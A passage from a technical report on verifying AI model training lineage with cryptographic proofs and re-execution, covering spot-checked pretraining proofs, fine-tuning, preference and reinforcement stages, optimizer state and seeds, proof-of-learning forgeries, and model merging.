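A larger gap is that both systems for language models freeze the base. Like Cursor with Composer 2, the company in the running example updates all of its model's weights, and none of these measurements covers a full update of 8 billion weights. The LoRA systems also change what passes to the next stage, because their output is the old base commitment together with a commitment to B and A. If the company then adds BA to W and distributes a single file, that addition is another stage and needs its own proof.

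### Checking selected steps of a pretraining run

Proving every step of a large pretraining run looks infeasible at these speeds. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design in which the trainer commits to everything as training proceeds, and an auditor later demands proofs for only a selection of steps. The three researchers have not built the system, and most of its overhead figures are estimates.

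Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the starting weights, the dataset and a detailed description of a training step. This makes the starting weights a committed input, which linking the proofs requires. The description stays secret, so the trainer does not have to reveal the model's architecture.

A genesis proof then ties these commitments to an actual calculation. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one full training step on them from the starting weights and proves the result. The trainer could not know the examples beforehand, so it could not have prepared a fake step for them.

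During the run, the trainer hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step and links the hashes into a chain. A device controlled by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between the machines. Without an independent record like this, a trainer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. When the auditor selects a step, the trainer loads the saved weights, repeats the step and supplies the intermediate values. The proof shows that these values match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the results is correct, so even a "full step" proof does not check every result in the step.

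The trainer can also commit to limits that every step proof has to respect. For computing power, the proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ Fmax.

A developer might commit to staying below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk apply. If each step takes 10²⁰ operations, training reaches the limit after 100,000 steps, and no valid proof exists for step 100,001. Other limits could rule out a reinforcement-learning phase or cap the share of the data that a public classifier flags.

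The design differs from the systems above mainly in its arithmetic. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The earlier systems avoid this problem by training or proving with whole-number approximations, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the calculation that the GPU actually performed, rounding included. Sumcheck and similar shortcuts rely on sums that do not depend on their order, so the design recomputes samples instead. It also requires the GPUs to produce the same bits every time, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in the team's test on a model with 7 billion weights.

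For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, they estimate that proving one full step would take 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. At that price, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume training costs. They suggest instead an audit of 10 full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, which would cost roughly $326,000.

Checking only selected steps works better for some questions than for others. A developer who wants to hide a tenfold excess of training data has to cheat in most steps, so a few checks would probably catch it. Replacing the weights with a competitor's takes only one false step, and an auditor who doesn't select that step may find nothing wrong with the others. A spot-checked edge in a lineage record would therefore be considerably weaker evidence of descent than a trajectory proof of every step.

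The hardest part of the design, a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, is still missing. The paper reports no known example for a model with even a million weights, and says that a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the protocol. zkDL and Kaizen have proved the backward pass for larger models, but with whole numbers. The paper's estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on solving this problem. The design also covers only dense models, in which every weight takes part in every calculation. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and the paper lists reinforcement learning as an open problem.

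### What a supervised stage adds

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same calculation as pretraining, so a system that can prove one can largely prove the other. The new input is a commitment to the example answers, and every batch in the proof must come from those answers. Akgül and colleagues let the trainer choose batches by a public rule that anyone can replay, or by a private one that hides which examples were used. Their system can also enforce a quota on each data source.

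The commitment has to fix which tokens in each text count toward the loss. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict the answer but not the user's question, so the trainer marks each token with a 1 or a 0 and adds up the loss only over tokens marked 1. Suppose the question is one token, to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, and the answer is two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss over the answer is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or 2.08. Including the question raises the loss to 4.38, and the update then also teaches the model to write questions. Both calculations use the same text, so a commitment to the text alone would allow either.

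### What a preference stage adds

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, needs a second model, called the reference, as well as the pairs of answers. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, and it keeps the new model from drifting too far.

For each answer, DPO calculates a log-ratio, the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives the answer divided by the probability that the reference gives it. The loss for a pair is

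−ln σ(β × (log-ratio of the better answer − log-ratio of the worse answer)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is a setting that controls the strength of the comparison. Let β be 0.1 and the log-ratios +2 and −1. The current model has then become about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the better answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to give the worse one. The difference is 3, β times the difference is 0.3, σ(0.3) is 0.574, and the loss is 0.554.

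If the trainer uses the current model as its own reference, both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, for every pair, however much the model has already learned. The model can still learn if the trainer treats the reference's probabilities as fixed numbers. However, the factor that scales a pair's effect on the weights, β × (1 − σ), is then 0.05 instead of the 0.043 given by the proper reference. With the proper reference, this factor shrinks as the model comes to favour the better answer, while with the substitute it stays at 0.05. The two runs therefore produce different models, even though they start from the same weights and use the same pairs.

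The statement for the stage therefore needs another committed input:

W2 = P(W1, Wref, D2, s),

where D2 is the set of pairs and s the settings, including β. If the company follows the usual practice, the reference commitment is simply C1 again, and the reader can confirm that the two strings match. A different string would mean that some other model shaped the result, and the record would have to show where that model came from.

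The extra proving work should be moderate. Liang and colleagues point out that preference training replaces only the loss and leaves the network unchanged, which suggests that existing trajectory systems could be extended to it. The reference model never changes, so the prover can calculate its probabilities once per answer and reuse them. A dataset of 50,000 pairs would need 100,000 forward passes through the reference model, however many times training repeats the data. The measurements above do not include these passes. A proof would not show that people preferred the answers marked as better. The commitment fixes the marks, and whoever collected them can sign a claim about how they did so.

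### What a reinforcement stage adds

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks and the scores a grader gives them. The weights change after every update, so the attempts in step 500 may come from a different model than those in step 499, and the proof has to cover how the attempts were generated as well as how the weights were updated. Otherwise a company could write the attempts itself, or take them from another model, and claim that the model being trained produced them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the random seeds in advance. The weights and the seed then determine each attempt, and the proof can show that the recorded text is what the model would have produced. The prover doesn't have to regenerate the text token by token, because a single forward pass over the finished text gives the probabilities at every position. Proving that pass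 would still add a lot of work to each step. Some training methods also ignore an update when a token's probability has changed too much, and the proof would have to cover that rule as well.

The record must identify what produced each score. For mathematics and programming, the grader may be a fixed rule, such as whether the code passes a set of tests, which the trainer can include in the committed procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with such tasks for this reason. Other tasks use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The proof then needs a commitment to the reward model's weights and must show how those weights produced each score. If a general-purpose language model does the grading, the commitment should also include the instructions it receives, because changing them can change the scores.

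Many tasks also involve an environment, which is everything the model acts on during an attempt. For a coding model, this may be a set of files, a terminal and a test program. The company can commit to an exact copy of these and prove what the test program did. It cannot do this for a live website. The record can keep a transcript of what the site returned, but if the company made the transcript, the reader has only the company's signed claim about that part of the stage.

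### From a chain to a graph

Because of these additional inputs, the record branches even if the company never splits its training as Cursor did. Suppose the company trains its reward model from W1 on human comparisons and uses W2 as the reference during reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Starts from | Other models involved | Data and surroundings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | W0 | none | example answers | W1 |
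| Preference training | W1 | W1 as reference | pairs of answers | W2 |
| Reward model training | W1 | none | human comparisons | R |
| Reinforcement learning | W2 | W2 as reference, R as grader | tasks and environment | W3 |

W3 now depends on W1 in two ways, through preference training and through the reward model. The company could instead have built R on another developer's public model. That model would then appear in W3's history even though none of its weights were copied into W3.

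The record should therefore label the role of each parent. To check whether W3 descends from Kimi K2.5 in the sense of the Composer 2 dispute, a reader needs only the starting weights of each stage. To learn which models influenced W3's behaviour, the reader also has to trace the references and graders, each of which may have a long lineage of its own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for this by giving a reward model's training run its own commitment, which the main run cites.

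Some branches of the record will probably be more fully proved than others. A company can prove every update of W3 without knowing where the reward model it downloaded came from, and the record would then show a proved stage with a grader of unknown history. If the company rents the grader from another company and sees only the scores, it cannot open a commitment to the grader's weights. The grader's owner would have to prove each score, or at least sign it.

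## What must be committed besides the weights when training stops and resumes?

Suppose the company in the running example interrupts supervised fine-tuning after 600 of 1,000 steps and continues a week later. The weight commitment at the end of the first part matches the one at the start of the second, so the boundary check succeeds. But step 601 also depends on other numbers that the training program carries from each step to the next. If the company changes them during the pause, the second part does not continue the first, even though both proofs are valid.

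Adam and AdamW, the most common update rules for language models, keep two running averages for every weight, and a resumable checkpoint includes them. For a model with 8 billion weights, the averages take up 64 gigabytes at 32 bits each, on top of 16 gigabytes for the weights. Developers who publish a model usually leave the averages out, so the company that downloaded W0 could not resume the laboratory's pretraining.

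### Resuming a stage or starting a new one

A resumed segment must continue exactly where training stopped, so that the segments together give the same result as an uninterrupted run. A new stage can instead start with empty optimizer averages and a new learning-rate schedule, as fine-tuning normally does, provided the company declares the reset in the record.

The statement for a segment therefore needs a second input and a second output. If Z stands for all the training state other than the weights, the prover shows that

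(Wout, Zout) = P(Win, Zin, D, s).

For a resumed segment, the commitments to both Win and Zin must match the previous segment's outputs. For a new stage, only the weights have to match, and the procedure P states the initial value of Z, usually zeros and a step count of zero. It makes sense to commit to W and Z separately so that a customer who receives only the weights can still recompute the commitment to W.

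### One Adam step

Adam's two averages are called moments. The first moment m tracks recent gradients, and the second moment v tracks their squares. When a new gradient g arrives, Adam calculates

m' = β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g
v' = β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

and changes the weight by −m' / √v' times the learning rate. (This leaves out weight decay and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Since both averages start at zero, they are too small early in training. Adam corrects for this by dividing m' by 1 − β1^t and v' by 1 − β2^t, where t is the step count. The correction fades as the step count grows.

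Let β1 be 0.9 and β2 0.999, and suppose that a longer run pauses after 10,000 steps, by which point the correction is negligible. One weight has a first moment of 0.1 and a second moment of 0.04, and its next gradient is −0.1. If training continues properly, m' is 0.08 and v' is 0.03997, so the weight moves by about −0.40 learning rates. After a full reset, m' is −0.01 and v' is 0.00001, which the correction for t = 1 turns into −0.1 and 0.01. The weight then moves by +1.0 learning rates, in the opposite direction. Partial resets give yet other results:

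| What the company keeps during the pause | Change in the weight, in learning rates |
|---|---|
| moments and step count | −0.40 |
| moments only | −0.13 |
| step count only | +3.16 |
| neither | +1.00 |

All four runs start from identical weights and use the same gradient.

A dishonest company could go much further if it may choose the starting moments. In the toy lineage, the honest weights after stage 1 were (3, 3) and the competitor's were (6, 0). With a learning rate of 0.001, moving the first weight from 3 to 6 requires a change of 3,000 times the learning rate. The company can make that change in a single step, with the gradient of −0.1, by setting the second moment to 0 and the first to about −10.5. A first moment of about +10.6 likewise takes the second weight from 3 to 0. No real sequence of gradients could produce these moments, since Adam with these settings can move a weight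 by at most about 7.3 times the learning rate per step. But a proof that covers only the new step would still verify. The company could therefore get from its committed checkpoint to almost any other weights in one "valid" segment, which defeats the purpose of the link.

### The rest of the training state

The other parts of Z give a dishonest trainer less power, but each leaves it a choice that the reader cannot see.

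| State | Purpose | What a trainer could do if it were free |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate position | sets how far the next step moves the weights | Go back to a higher rate. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 1,000 steps, restarting the schedule after step 600 makes the next step 2.5 times as large. |
| Position in the data order | determines which examples come next | Repeat the first 600 batches and never reach the last 400. |
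| Random-number state | controls the next shuffle and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training | Draw again until the result is convenient. |
| Loss scale | keeps small gradients from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic; the program skips an update if the scaled numbers overflow | Raise the scale so that an unwelcome batch overflows and has no effect. |
| Running average of the weights | some developers release it instead of the last weights | Start it from another model. If the average keeps 99.9 percent of its old value at each step, the starting value still makes up 37 percent of it after 1,000 steps. |

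Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and round it to 16 bits for most calculations and for release. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. The 32-bit copy keeps such small changes until they add up. A resumed segment has to start from the 32-bit copy, so that copy must be committed too, because a commitment to the published 16-bit file does not determine its exact values.

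### How two designs handle this state

The fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues commits to both optimizer moments at every step. Its running hash covers the learning rate, the batch, the step and epoch numbers, and an identifier for the schedule. The proof checks β1, β2, the weight decay and the schedule against a public hash of the training description. This stops a trainer from altering the optimizer or skipping a step within a run.

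The protection is less clear when training stops and resumes. The optimizer's moments are part of the prover's secret input, and the public inputs include only the hash of the starting weights. The formal statement requires that suitable moments exist for every step but does not specify their starting values. To use the system for resumed segments, a developer would have to publish a commitment to the moments at the end of one segment and require the next proof to start from those same moments.

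The pretraining design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which has not been implemented, includes the optimizer state in the commitment for every step. The trainer must derive every batch and random choice from the committed dataset, a master seed and a list of registered random components, and loss scaling must follow a declared rule. The design does not certify anything outside this list.

An auditor may ask about a step long after the run has ended, so the trainer must either have kept everything or be able to replay the run from saved checkpoints. For a replay, the design requires the state of the optimizer, the data loader and the random components, the committed seed schedule, the commitments at the checkpoint intervals, and details of numerical precision and the order in which the GPUs add numbers. Resuming on a different number of GPUs may change that order, and therefore the last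 digits of every weight. If the trainer cannot open a step that the auditor selected, the audit fails, and the auditor does not select another step.

The paper's storage estimate looks too low for this purpose. It allows 810 gigabytes per step for a model with 405 billion weights, which is only enough for the weights at 16 bits. Storing the optimizer's two 32-bit moments for each weight would add about 3.2 terabytes, and nobody can recompute the update without them.

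### Seeds and data order as free choices

Even when the state is complete and unbroken, the trainer still chooses the initial seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. The seed typically determines the order of the training examples, and order alone can influence what a model learns. A trainer can try many seeds and publish the run it likes best, and the proof will still be valid. If one seed in a hundred produces the quirk the trainer wants, 300 runs have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

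Requiring a proof adds little to the work of trying many seeds, because the trainer proves only the run it keeps. By VeriLoRA's figures, proving a fine-tuning step takes 137 times as long as running it, so a company could try a hundred seeds in less time than it needs to prove one run.

How much a trainer gains by searching through seeds depends on the data. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, searching through 1,000 seeds could change only 1.5 percent of the confident predictions on one dataset, far below the worst case. But it could change more than 43 percent of the predictions with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 on each of the five datasets. The models were logistic regressions, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

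Neither of the two designs above fully removes the trainer's choice of seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the trainer commit to the master seed before training, but the trainer still picks it. This is probably harmless for a $100 million pretraining run, which is too expensive to repeat 300 times, but not for a fine-tuning run that takes an afternoon. In their private sampling mode, Akgül and colleagues use a secret random number as the seed. Unless the trainer commits to that number in advance, the trainer can redraw it any number of times.

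### Fixing the seed with public randomness

One remedy would be to derive the seed from a hash of the training data itself instead of its commitment. Tan and colleagues note that the trainer would then have to prove in zero knowledge that the randomness is consistent with the committed data, which adds significant overhead.

A better approach is to commit first and let someone else supply the randomness afterwards. A randomness beacon is a public service that regularly publishes random values that nobody is supposed to be able to predict. The trainer registers its commitments to the starting weights, the training state, the data and the procedure, waits for the next beacon value b, and uses

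seed = H(C0, CZ, CD, CP, b).

Readers can compute this seed from public strings, so the proof does not have to hash the data. If the order of the examples must stay secret, the trainer can also commit to a secret number beforehand and mix it into the seed inside the proof. Either way, the proof has to show that training used the random numbers that follow from the seed. This takes little computation for shuffling but more for methods that add random noise to every weight. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, found that verifying a single noise value took about a quarter as long as verifying a gradient.

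Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) built a system that works in this order, though it chooses audit samples rather than training seeds (*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*). The data holder sends its commitment to several independent servers, and the beacon value published two rounds later determines the sample. Rounds are three seconds apart. Servers reject commitments that arrive too late, and one honest server among those the auditor requires is enough to prevent backdating.

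This approach requires some trust in the beacon and depends on an outside service, and Tan and colleagues count both as drawbacks. Several parties usually run a beacon together. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that if all of them are corrupt, users have no guarantee that a published value is fresh.

A company could also register the same training plan many times, with slightly different commitments, and keep the run with the most convenient seed. In an example by Karamuk and colleagues, a dataset of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones, and the auditor inspects 10 percent. A single draw has a 35 percent chance of missing all ten, but a data holder who can secretly make five draws has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one that does. To prevent this, their servers accept only one commitment per name, and the auditor fixes the name in advance. After the draw, the auditor checks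 directly with the servers what they registered, so the data holder cannot drop a bad draw and blame a technical failure.

The same rule would suit training seeds, except in how it treats missing proofs. Under Karamuk and colleagues' rule, an audit fails even if the cause was a genuine server fault. Training runs often crash or diverge for honest reasons, so a lineage record should list a registered run without a proof as abandoned rather than treat it as fraud. Resumed segments must also keep the original seed and random-number state, because otherwise each pause would give the company a new random draw.

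### Runs and checkpoints that the record leaves out

A company can privately try twenty learning rates and data mixtures and register only the one that worked best, so the record would not show the other runs. A beacon keeps the company from rehearsing the exact run, because the company does not know the seed, but the beacon does not prevent these private trials.

The company also chooses when to stop. Akgül and colleagues hold out 5 percent of the examples for early stopping, which ends training when results on those examples no longer improve, but their proofs do not cover these evaluations. The proofs therefore show how many valid steps the model went through, but not why training ended there. The company could register a fixed number of steps, or make the stopping rule part of the procedure and prove each evaluation. For the 200,000 examples that Akgül and colleagues use, each evaluation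 would take 10,000 forward passes, about as many as 156 training steps with 64 examples each.

Choosing among saved checkpoints has a similar effect. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and a benchmark measures each with an independent random error of typically one point. The highest-scoring one will then score about 1.5 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the actual inflation is probably smaller, but a proof of training does not reveal it. A company can reduce doubt about the score by committing to every saved checkpoint and declaring the selection rule in advance.

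### Low-rank adapters

With low-rank adaptation, the company trains only the small matrices B and A and leaves the base matrix W unchanged. To make a checkpoint resumable, it must commit to W, B and A separately rather than to the combined weights W + BA, because different pairs of B and A can have the same product and still train differently.

If a single weight W is 3, the combined weight W + BA is 4 both when B = 2 and A = 0.5 and when B = 1 and A = 1. If the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to the combined weight, the gradient for B is A, and the gradient for A is B. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the first pair to B = 1.95 and A = 0.3, for a combined weight of 3.585, and the second to B = 0.9 and A = 0.9, for a combined weight of 3.81. A commitment to only the combined weight of 4 would have allowed either continuation. With Adam, the committed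 state must also include the moments for B and A, but W has no moments to include.

Separate commitments also suit a service that keeps one base model in memory and switches between adapters for different customers. Each adapter's entry can cite the same base commitment, and if the base is public, anyone can check that commitment. The record must also fix where each adapter attaches and the factor that scales BA before it is added, since the same matrices give a different model if the factor is 2 instead of 1.

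The company should commit to the combined weights once it has added BA to W and the next stage starts from the resulting file, for example to update all the weights or compress them. A customer who receives only that file can check this commitment but not the separate ones. If the company wants to resume adapter training later, it should also keep the separate commitments, because nobody can recover the original B and A from the combined weights, even with W.

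## What do the attacks on checkpoint-based training proofs teach?

Several years before the fine-tuning systems described above, researchers tried a method that used much less computation to check where a model came from. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats parts of the run and compares the results. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, but it turned out to take far less. The forgeries worked because the verifier accepted approximate matches, let the trainer choose the data afterwards, and left most of the run unchecked. Some cryptographic designs for training proofs share at least one of these features.

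### Logging a run and repeating parts of it

The trainer saves the weights every k steps. The log also lists which examples went into each batch, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. Training itself doesn't change. To check a segment, the verifier loads the saved weights, repeats the next k steps with the logged batches, and compares its result W' with the checkpoint W that the trainer saved at that point. The segment passes if

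distance between W' and W ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because GPU rounding differences, described earlier, mean that two honest runs rarely give the same weights. Jia and colleagues measured this error by training ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They divided each error by the distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 means that the repeat ended as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, from the same starting weights and with the same batches, gave 0.955. Deterministic software settings reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On the larger ResNet-50,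 they did not reduce the error. The verifier therefore has to check short segments, in which the error has little time to grow.

Repeating every segment would take about as long as training, so the verifier checks only the largest updates in each epoch. This is meant to catch a simple fraud in which someone with a stolen model trains a fresh one for a while, jumps to the stolen weights, and logs everything as one run. In a test, the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, and much longer than any genuine update. Checking the largest update in each of the 200 epochs would catch it, whereas 200 random steps would include it only one time in 390.

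Proof-of-learning also had an early form of lineage. The starting weights had to look random in a statistical test or come with a proof of their own, and Jia and colleagues called the linked proofs a chain of trust. They pointed out that the proofs' chances of passing multiply along the chain. If an honest proof passes 99 percent of the time, an honest chain of ten passes only about 90 percent of the time. Loosening the tolerance would let more honest chains pass, but also more forgeries.

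### Forgeries with altered data

The same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged logs for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 categories) and ResNet-18 on ten categories of the ImageNet photo collection. Their forger had the final weights and could alter the training data, as the original threat model allowed. The alterations to the pictures were invisible to the eye. Forged logs of certain lengths had smaller errors than honest ones and took less time to make. On CIFAR-10 these lengths were 1,000 to 4,000 steps, or up to 6,000 with a faster version of the attack, compared with 78,000 for honest training. The forger could use a slower GPU than the honest trainer, and even pictures the honest trainer had never used.

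Jia and colleagues assumed that connecting two given checkpoints with training data is at least as hard as training. That assumption failed because the data only had to bring the model close to the next checkpoint. When Zhang and colleagues tried to move a model all the way to the stolen weights with one altered batch, the error was about eight times that of an honest log. The later attacks succeeded by keeping neighbouring checkpoints within the tolerance of each other.

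Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can easily defeat the attack. They suggest tightening the tolerance as training proceeds, though they expect a forger to get around this. They also suggest replacing the log with a cryptographic proof, though they considered its overhead overwhelming.

### The original authors break their own scheme

Congyu Fang, Jia and the original paper's six other authors replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They accept that the scheme is insecure but object to the evidence. The attack by Zhang and colleagues works only when the gaps between checkpoints are long, and the verifier sets their length. On CIFAR-100, the attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues made both the gap and the tolerance ten times smaller.

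This defence is only partly convincing. The original paper had presented a checkpoint roughly once per epoch, or every 390 steps, as good enough, and Zhang and colleagues had used a stricter interval of 100 steps. Saving every 10 steps means storing 39 times as many checkpoints as saving once per epoch. In the running example, a resumable checkpoint takes up 80 gigabytes, so a 1,000-step fine-tuning run would need 8 terabytes at that rate.

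Fang and colleagues then present two forgeries of their own, tested on the same ResNet models and CIFAR datasets. The first exploits the fixed tolerance δ. If every logged update is far smaller than δ, the logged and repeated updates agree to within δ whatever the data. This forgery passed even when the verifier checked every update, and each logged update took no more computation than one forward pass. The second exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check. The forger does five genuine updates per epoch and makes them the largest, so a verifier who checks the five largest finds nothing wrong. Jia and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that a forger who knows the number of checks could do this, and suggested adding some random checks.

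Fang and colleagues repair this by scaling the tolerance to the size of the update, so tiny updates get a tiny tolerance. An update passes only if the difference between its logged and repeated versions is smaller than either version. The rule also limits direction, because two versions that differ by less than the length of either must point less than 60 degrees apart. It stopped every attack known at the time, including the new ones, but they could not prove that it is the best possible rule or that nobody will evade it.

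They also tried to produce a log in which every update is genuine but which still ends at the stolen weights. Neither reordering the training data nor inventing new data worked. They caution that other methods might, and conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure.

### What carries over to chained proofs

In proof-of-learning, every saved checkpoint is a boundary between segments. The verifier's rerun of one segment ends near the checkpoint, and the next starts exactly at it, so each boundary can hide a jump of up to the tolerance δ. In the toy lineage, the honest weights (3, 3) and the competitor's (6, 0) are 4.24 apart. With δ = 0.05, jumps at 85 boundaries could cover that distance without any training. Requiring weight commitments to match leaves no room for these jumps. Jia and colleagues considered hashing the checkpoints in a Merkle tree but decided against it,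 because the verifier's slightly different weights would produce different hashes.

Exact boundaries don't remove approximation within a training step, though. If the interval that Akgül and colleagues allow around each updated number were one storage step of 0.00006 either way, a trainer could shift every number by 0.06 over 1,000 training steps, not counting how later steps amplify the change. That would be a large change, since many language models start training from random weights of around 0.02. The record should state the error budget for the whole stage, or the proof should enforce a rounding rule that allows only one result.

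The trainer has to commit to the data before training, because Zhang and colleagues' forger chose the weights first and then made data to fit them. A commitment published with the finished proof would not have prevented this, since it only stops the trainer from changing the data later. Fang and colleagues recommend a timestamped commitment and see no need to publish the data, although the original paper had preferred publishing it. The starting weights should also come from a public seed, which determines each number and its position. The statistical test for randomness could reject ResNet-20's weights after about seven training steps, but it ignores the order of the numbers, so Zhang and colleagues passed it with random numbers they had deliberately arranged.

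A verifier can safely skip segments only if an error anywhere in the run would also show up in the segments it checks. Fang and colleagues call such a selection representative, and nobody knows how to find one smaller than the whole run. A single false step can therefore escape the spot checks proposed for pretraining. The trainer must at least be unable to predict which steps the verifier will choose.

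Proof-of-learning's goal was also weaker than cryptographic soundness. It was designed to make forging a log take at least as much computation as training, which would protect a large pretraining run much better than a small fine-tuning run. Breaking a cryptographic proof takes an astronomically large amount of computation, regardless of how much the training run used.

Finally, a valid training path may not be the one that originally produced the weights. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, a thief with the data can train honestly, arrive at the owner's weights and log a genuine run. Fang and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do this efficiently for a neural network. Proving every step exactly doesn't help here, because the thief's claim to have run the training would be true. An earlier timestamp on the owner's commitment at least shows that the owner had the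 weights first.

The table shows which of these weaknesses remain under three kinds of cryptographic proof, assuming that the proofs themselves are sound.

| Weakness | Every step proved exactly | Every step proved within an error interval | Sampled steps proved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviations add up | no | yes, up to the error budget | yes, in unchecked steps |
| Trainer makes data to fit the weights | only if the data lead to exactly those weights | easier, depending on the interval | easier, since unchecked steps can be false |
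| A false step goes unnoticed | no | no, unless it fits within the interval | yes, if nobody selects it |
| The proved path is not the historical one | yes | yes | yes |

### Can re-execution do without a tolerance?

Much of the trouble above would disappear if honest reruns of the same training gave identical weights. Several groups have worked towards this since 2025 and have succeeded for some computations.

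*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) relies on it to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to two or more trainers, and if their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the job. Suppose two trainers disagree after 8,000 steps, and each has hashed 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee compares the hashes and finds the first 400-step segment in which they diverge. Both trainers repeat that segment, hashing every 20 steps, and then repeat the first 20-step interval in which they diverge, hashing every step. This narrows the dispute to a single step after each trainer has repeated 420 steps, about 5 percent of the run. The trainers then hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree.

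The client gets the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them collude on the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

For this to work, honest trainers must get exactly the same results, down to the last bit. Otherwise, the referee would find one of them at fault over a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that always adds numbers in the same order, whichever GPU runs it. Training a language model with 1 billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights took 126 percent longer. With two trainers on A100s, the 1-billion-weight model needs about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run, far below VeriLoRA's factor of 137 for proving a fine-tuning step. But RepOps currently works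 only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, and developers usually train large models on many GPUs with shorter numbers.

An earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, which Arun and colleagues summarize, calculates with extra digits and rounds the result. The trainer records the borderline cases so that the verifier can round them the same way. This record takes up 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the method works only if hardware differences stay within the extra digits.

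*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trainer's computation unchanged and instead simulates the GPU on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues determined by experiment how NVIDIA's matrix units add and round. When multiplying 16-bit numbers, for example, the Ampere generation adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the later Hopper generation adds them all at once and keeps one more bit. Their simulator reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications bit for bit, and it covers three GPU generations. They have not yet built it into a complete model, and operations such as attention and training across many GPUs still need work. They also criticize methods that ignore hardware differences as "small enough", since a dishonest provider might hide harmful changes in those differences.

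Research on checking a model's answers supports the same conclusion. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own service, states that disputes can be settled by simple comparison only if repeated runs give bit-identical results. According to *DiFR* (2025), exact comparison is possible when the hardware and software are fixed, but verifiers who accept several configurations will probably still need statistical tolerances. A lineage record based on re-execution should therefore specify the GPU type, software version and order of operations as part of the declared procedure.

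Like the history digests discussed earlier, Verde's hashes could not link two stages as they are, because each one covers all the operations of the latest training step. The stage would have to end with a separate commitment to the weights, tied to the hashes of the updated weights that Verde already records. A company that wants to keep its weights and data secret could use this method only with trainers it trusts to see both.

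## What happens to the record when models are merged?

A developer can produce a new checkpoint without any training by merging existing ones, which means calculating each new weight from the corresponding weights of several models. If the company in the running example fine-tunes one copy of W0 on mathematics and another on code, it can merge the two results in the hope of getting one model with both skills. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) merged models with 13 billion weights this way without a GPU.

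Merging by simple arithmetic needs no training data, gradients or optimizer state, so proving it should take far less computation than proving training. Nobody appears to have published a proof system for merging, though, so the constructions below are inferences from tools built for other purposes.

### The merging rules

The simplest rule is averaging. With n parents,

Wout = (W1 + W2 + … + Wn) / n.

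A weighted average multiplies each parent by its own coefficient, and the coefficients add up to 1.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with differences instead. They subtract the base from each fine-tuned model to get a task vector, τi = Wi − W0, and add the vectors to the base:

Wout = W0 + λ × (τ1 + τ2 + … + τn),

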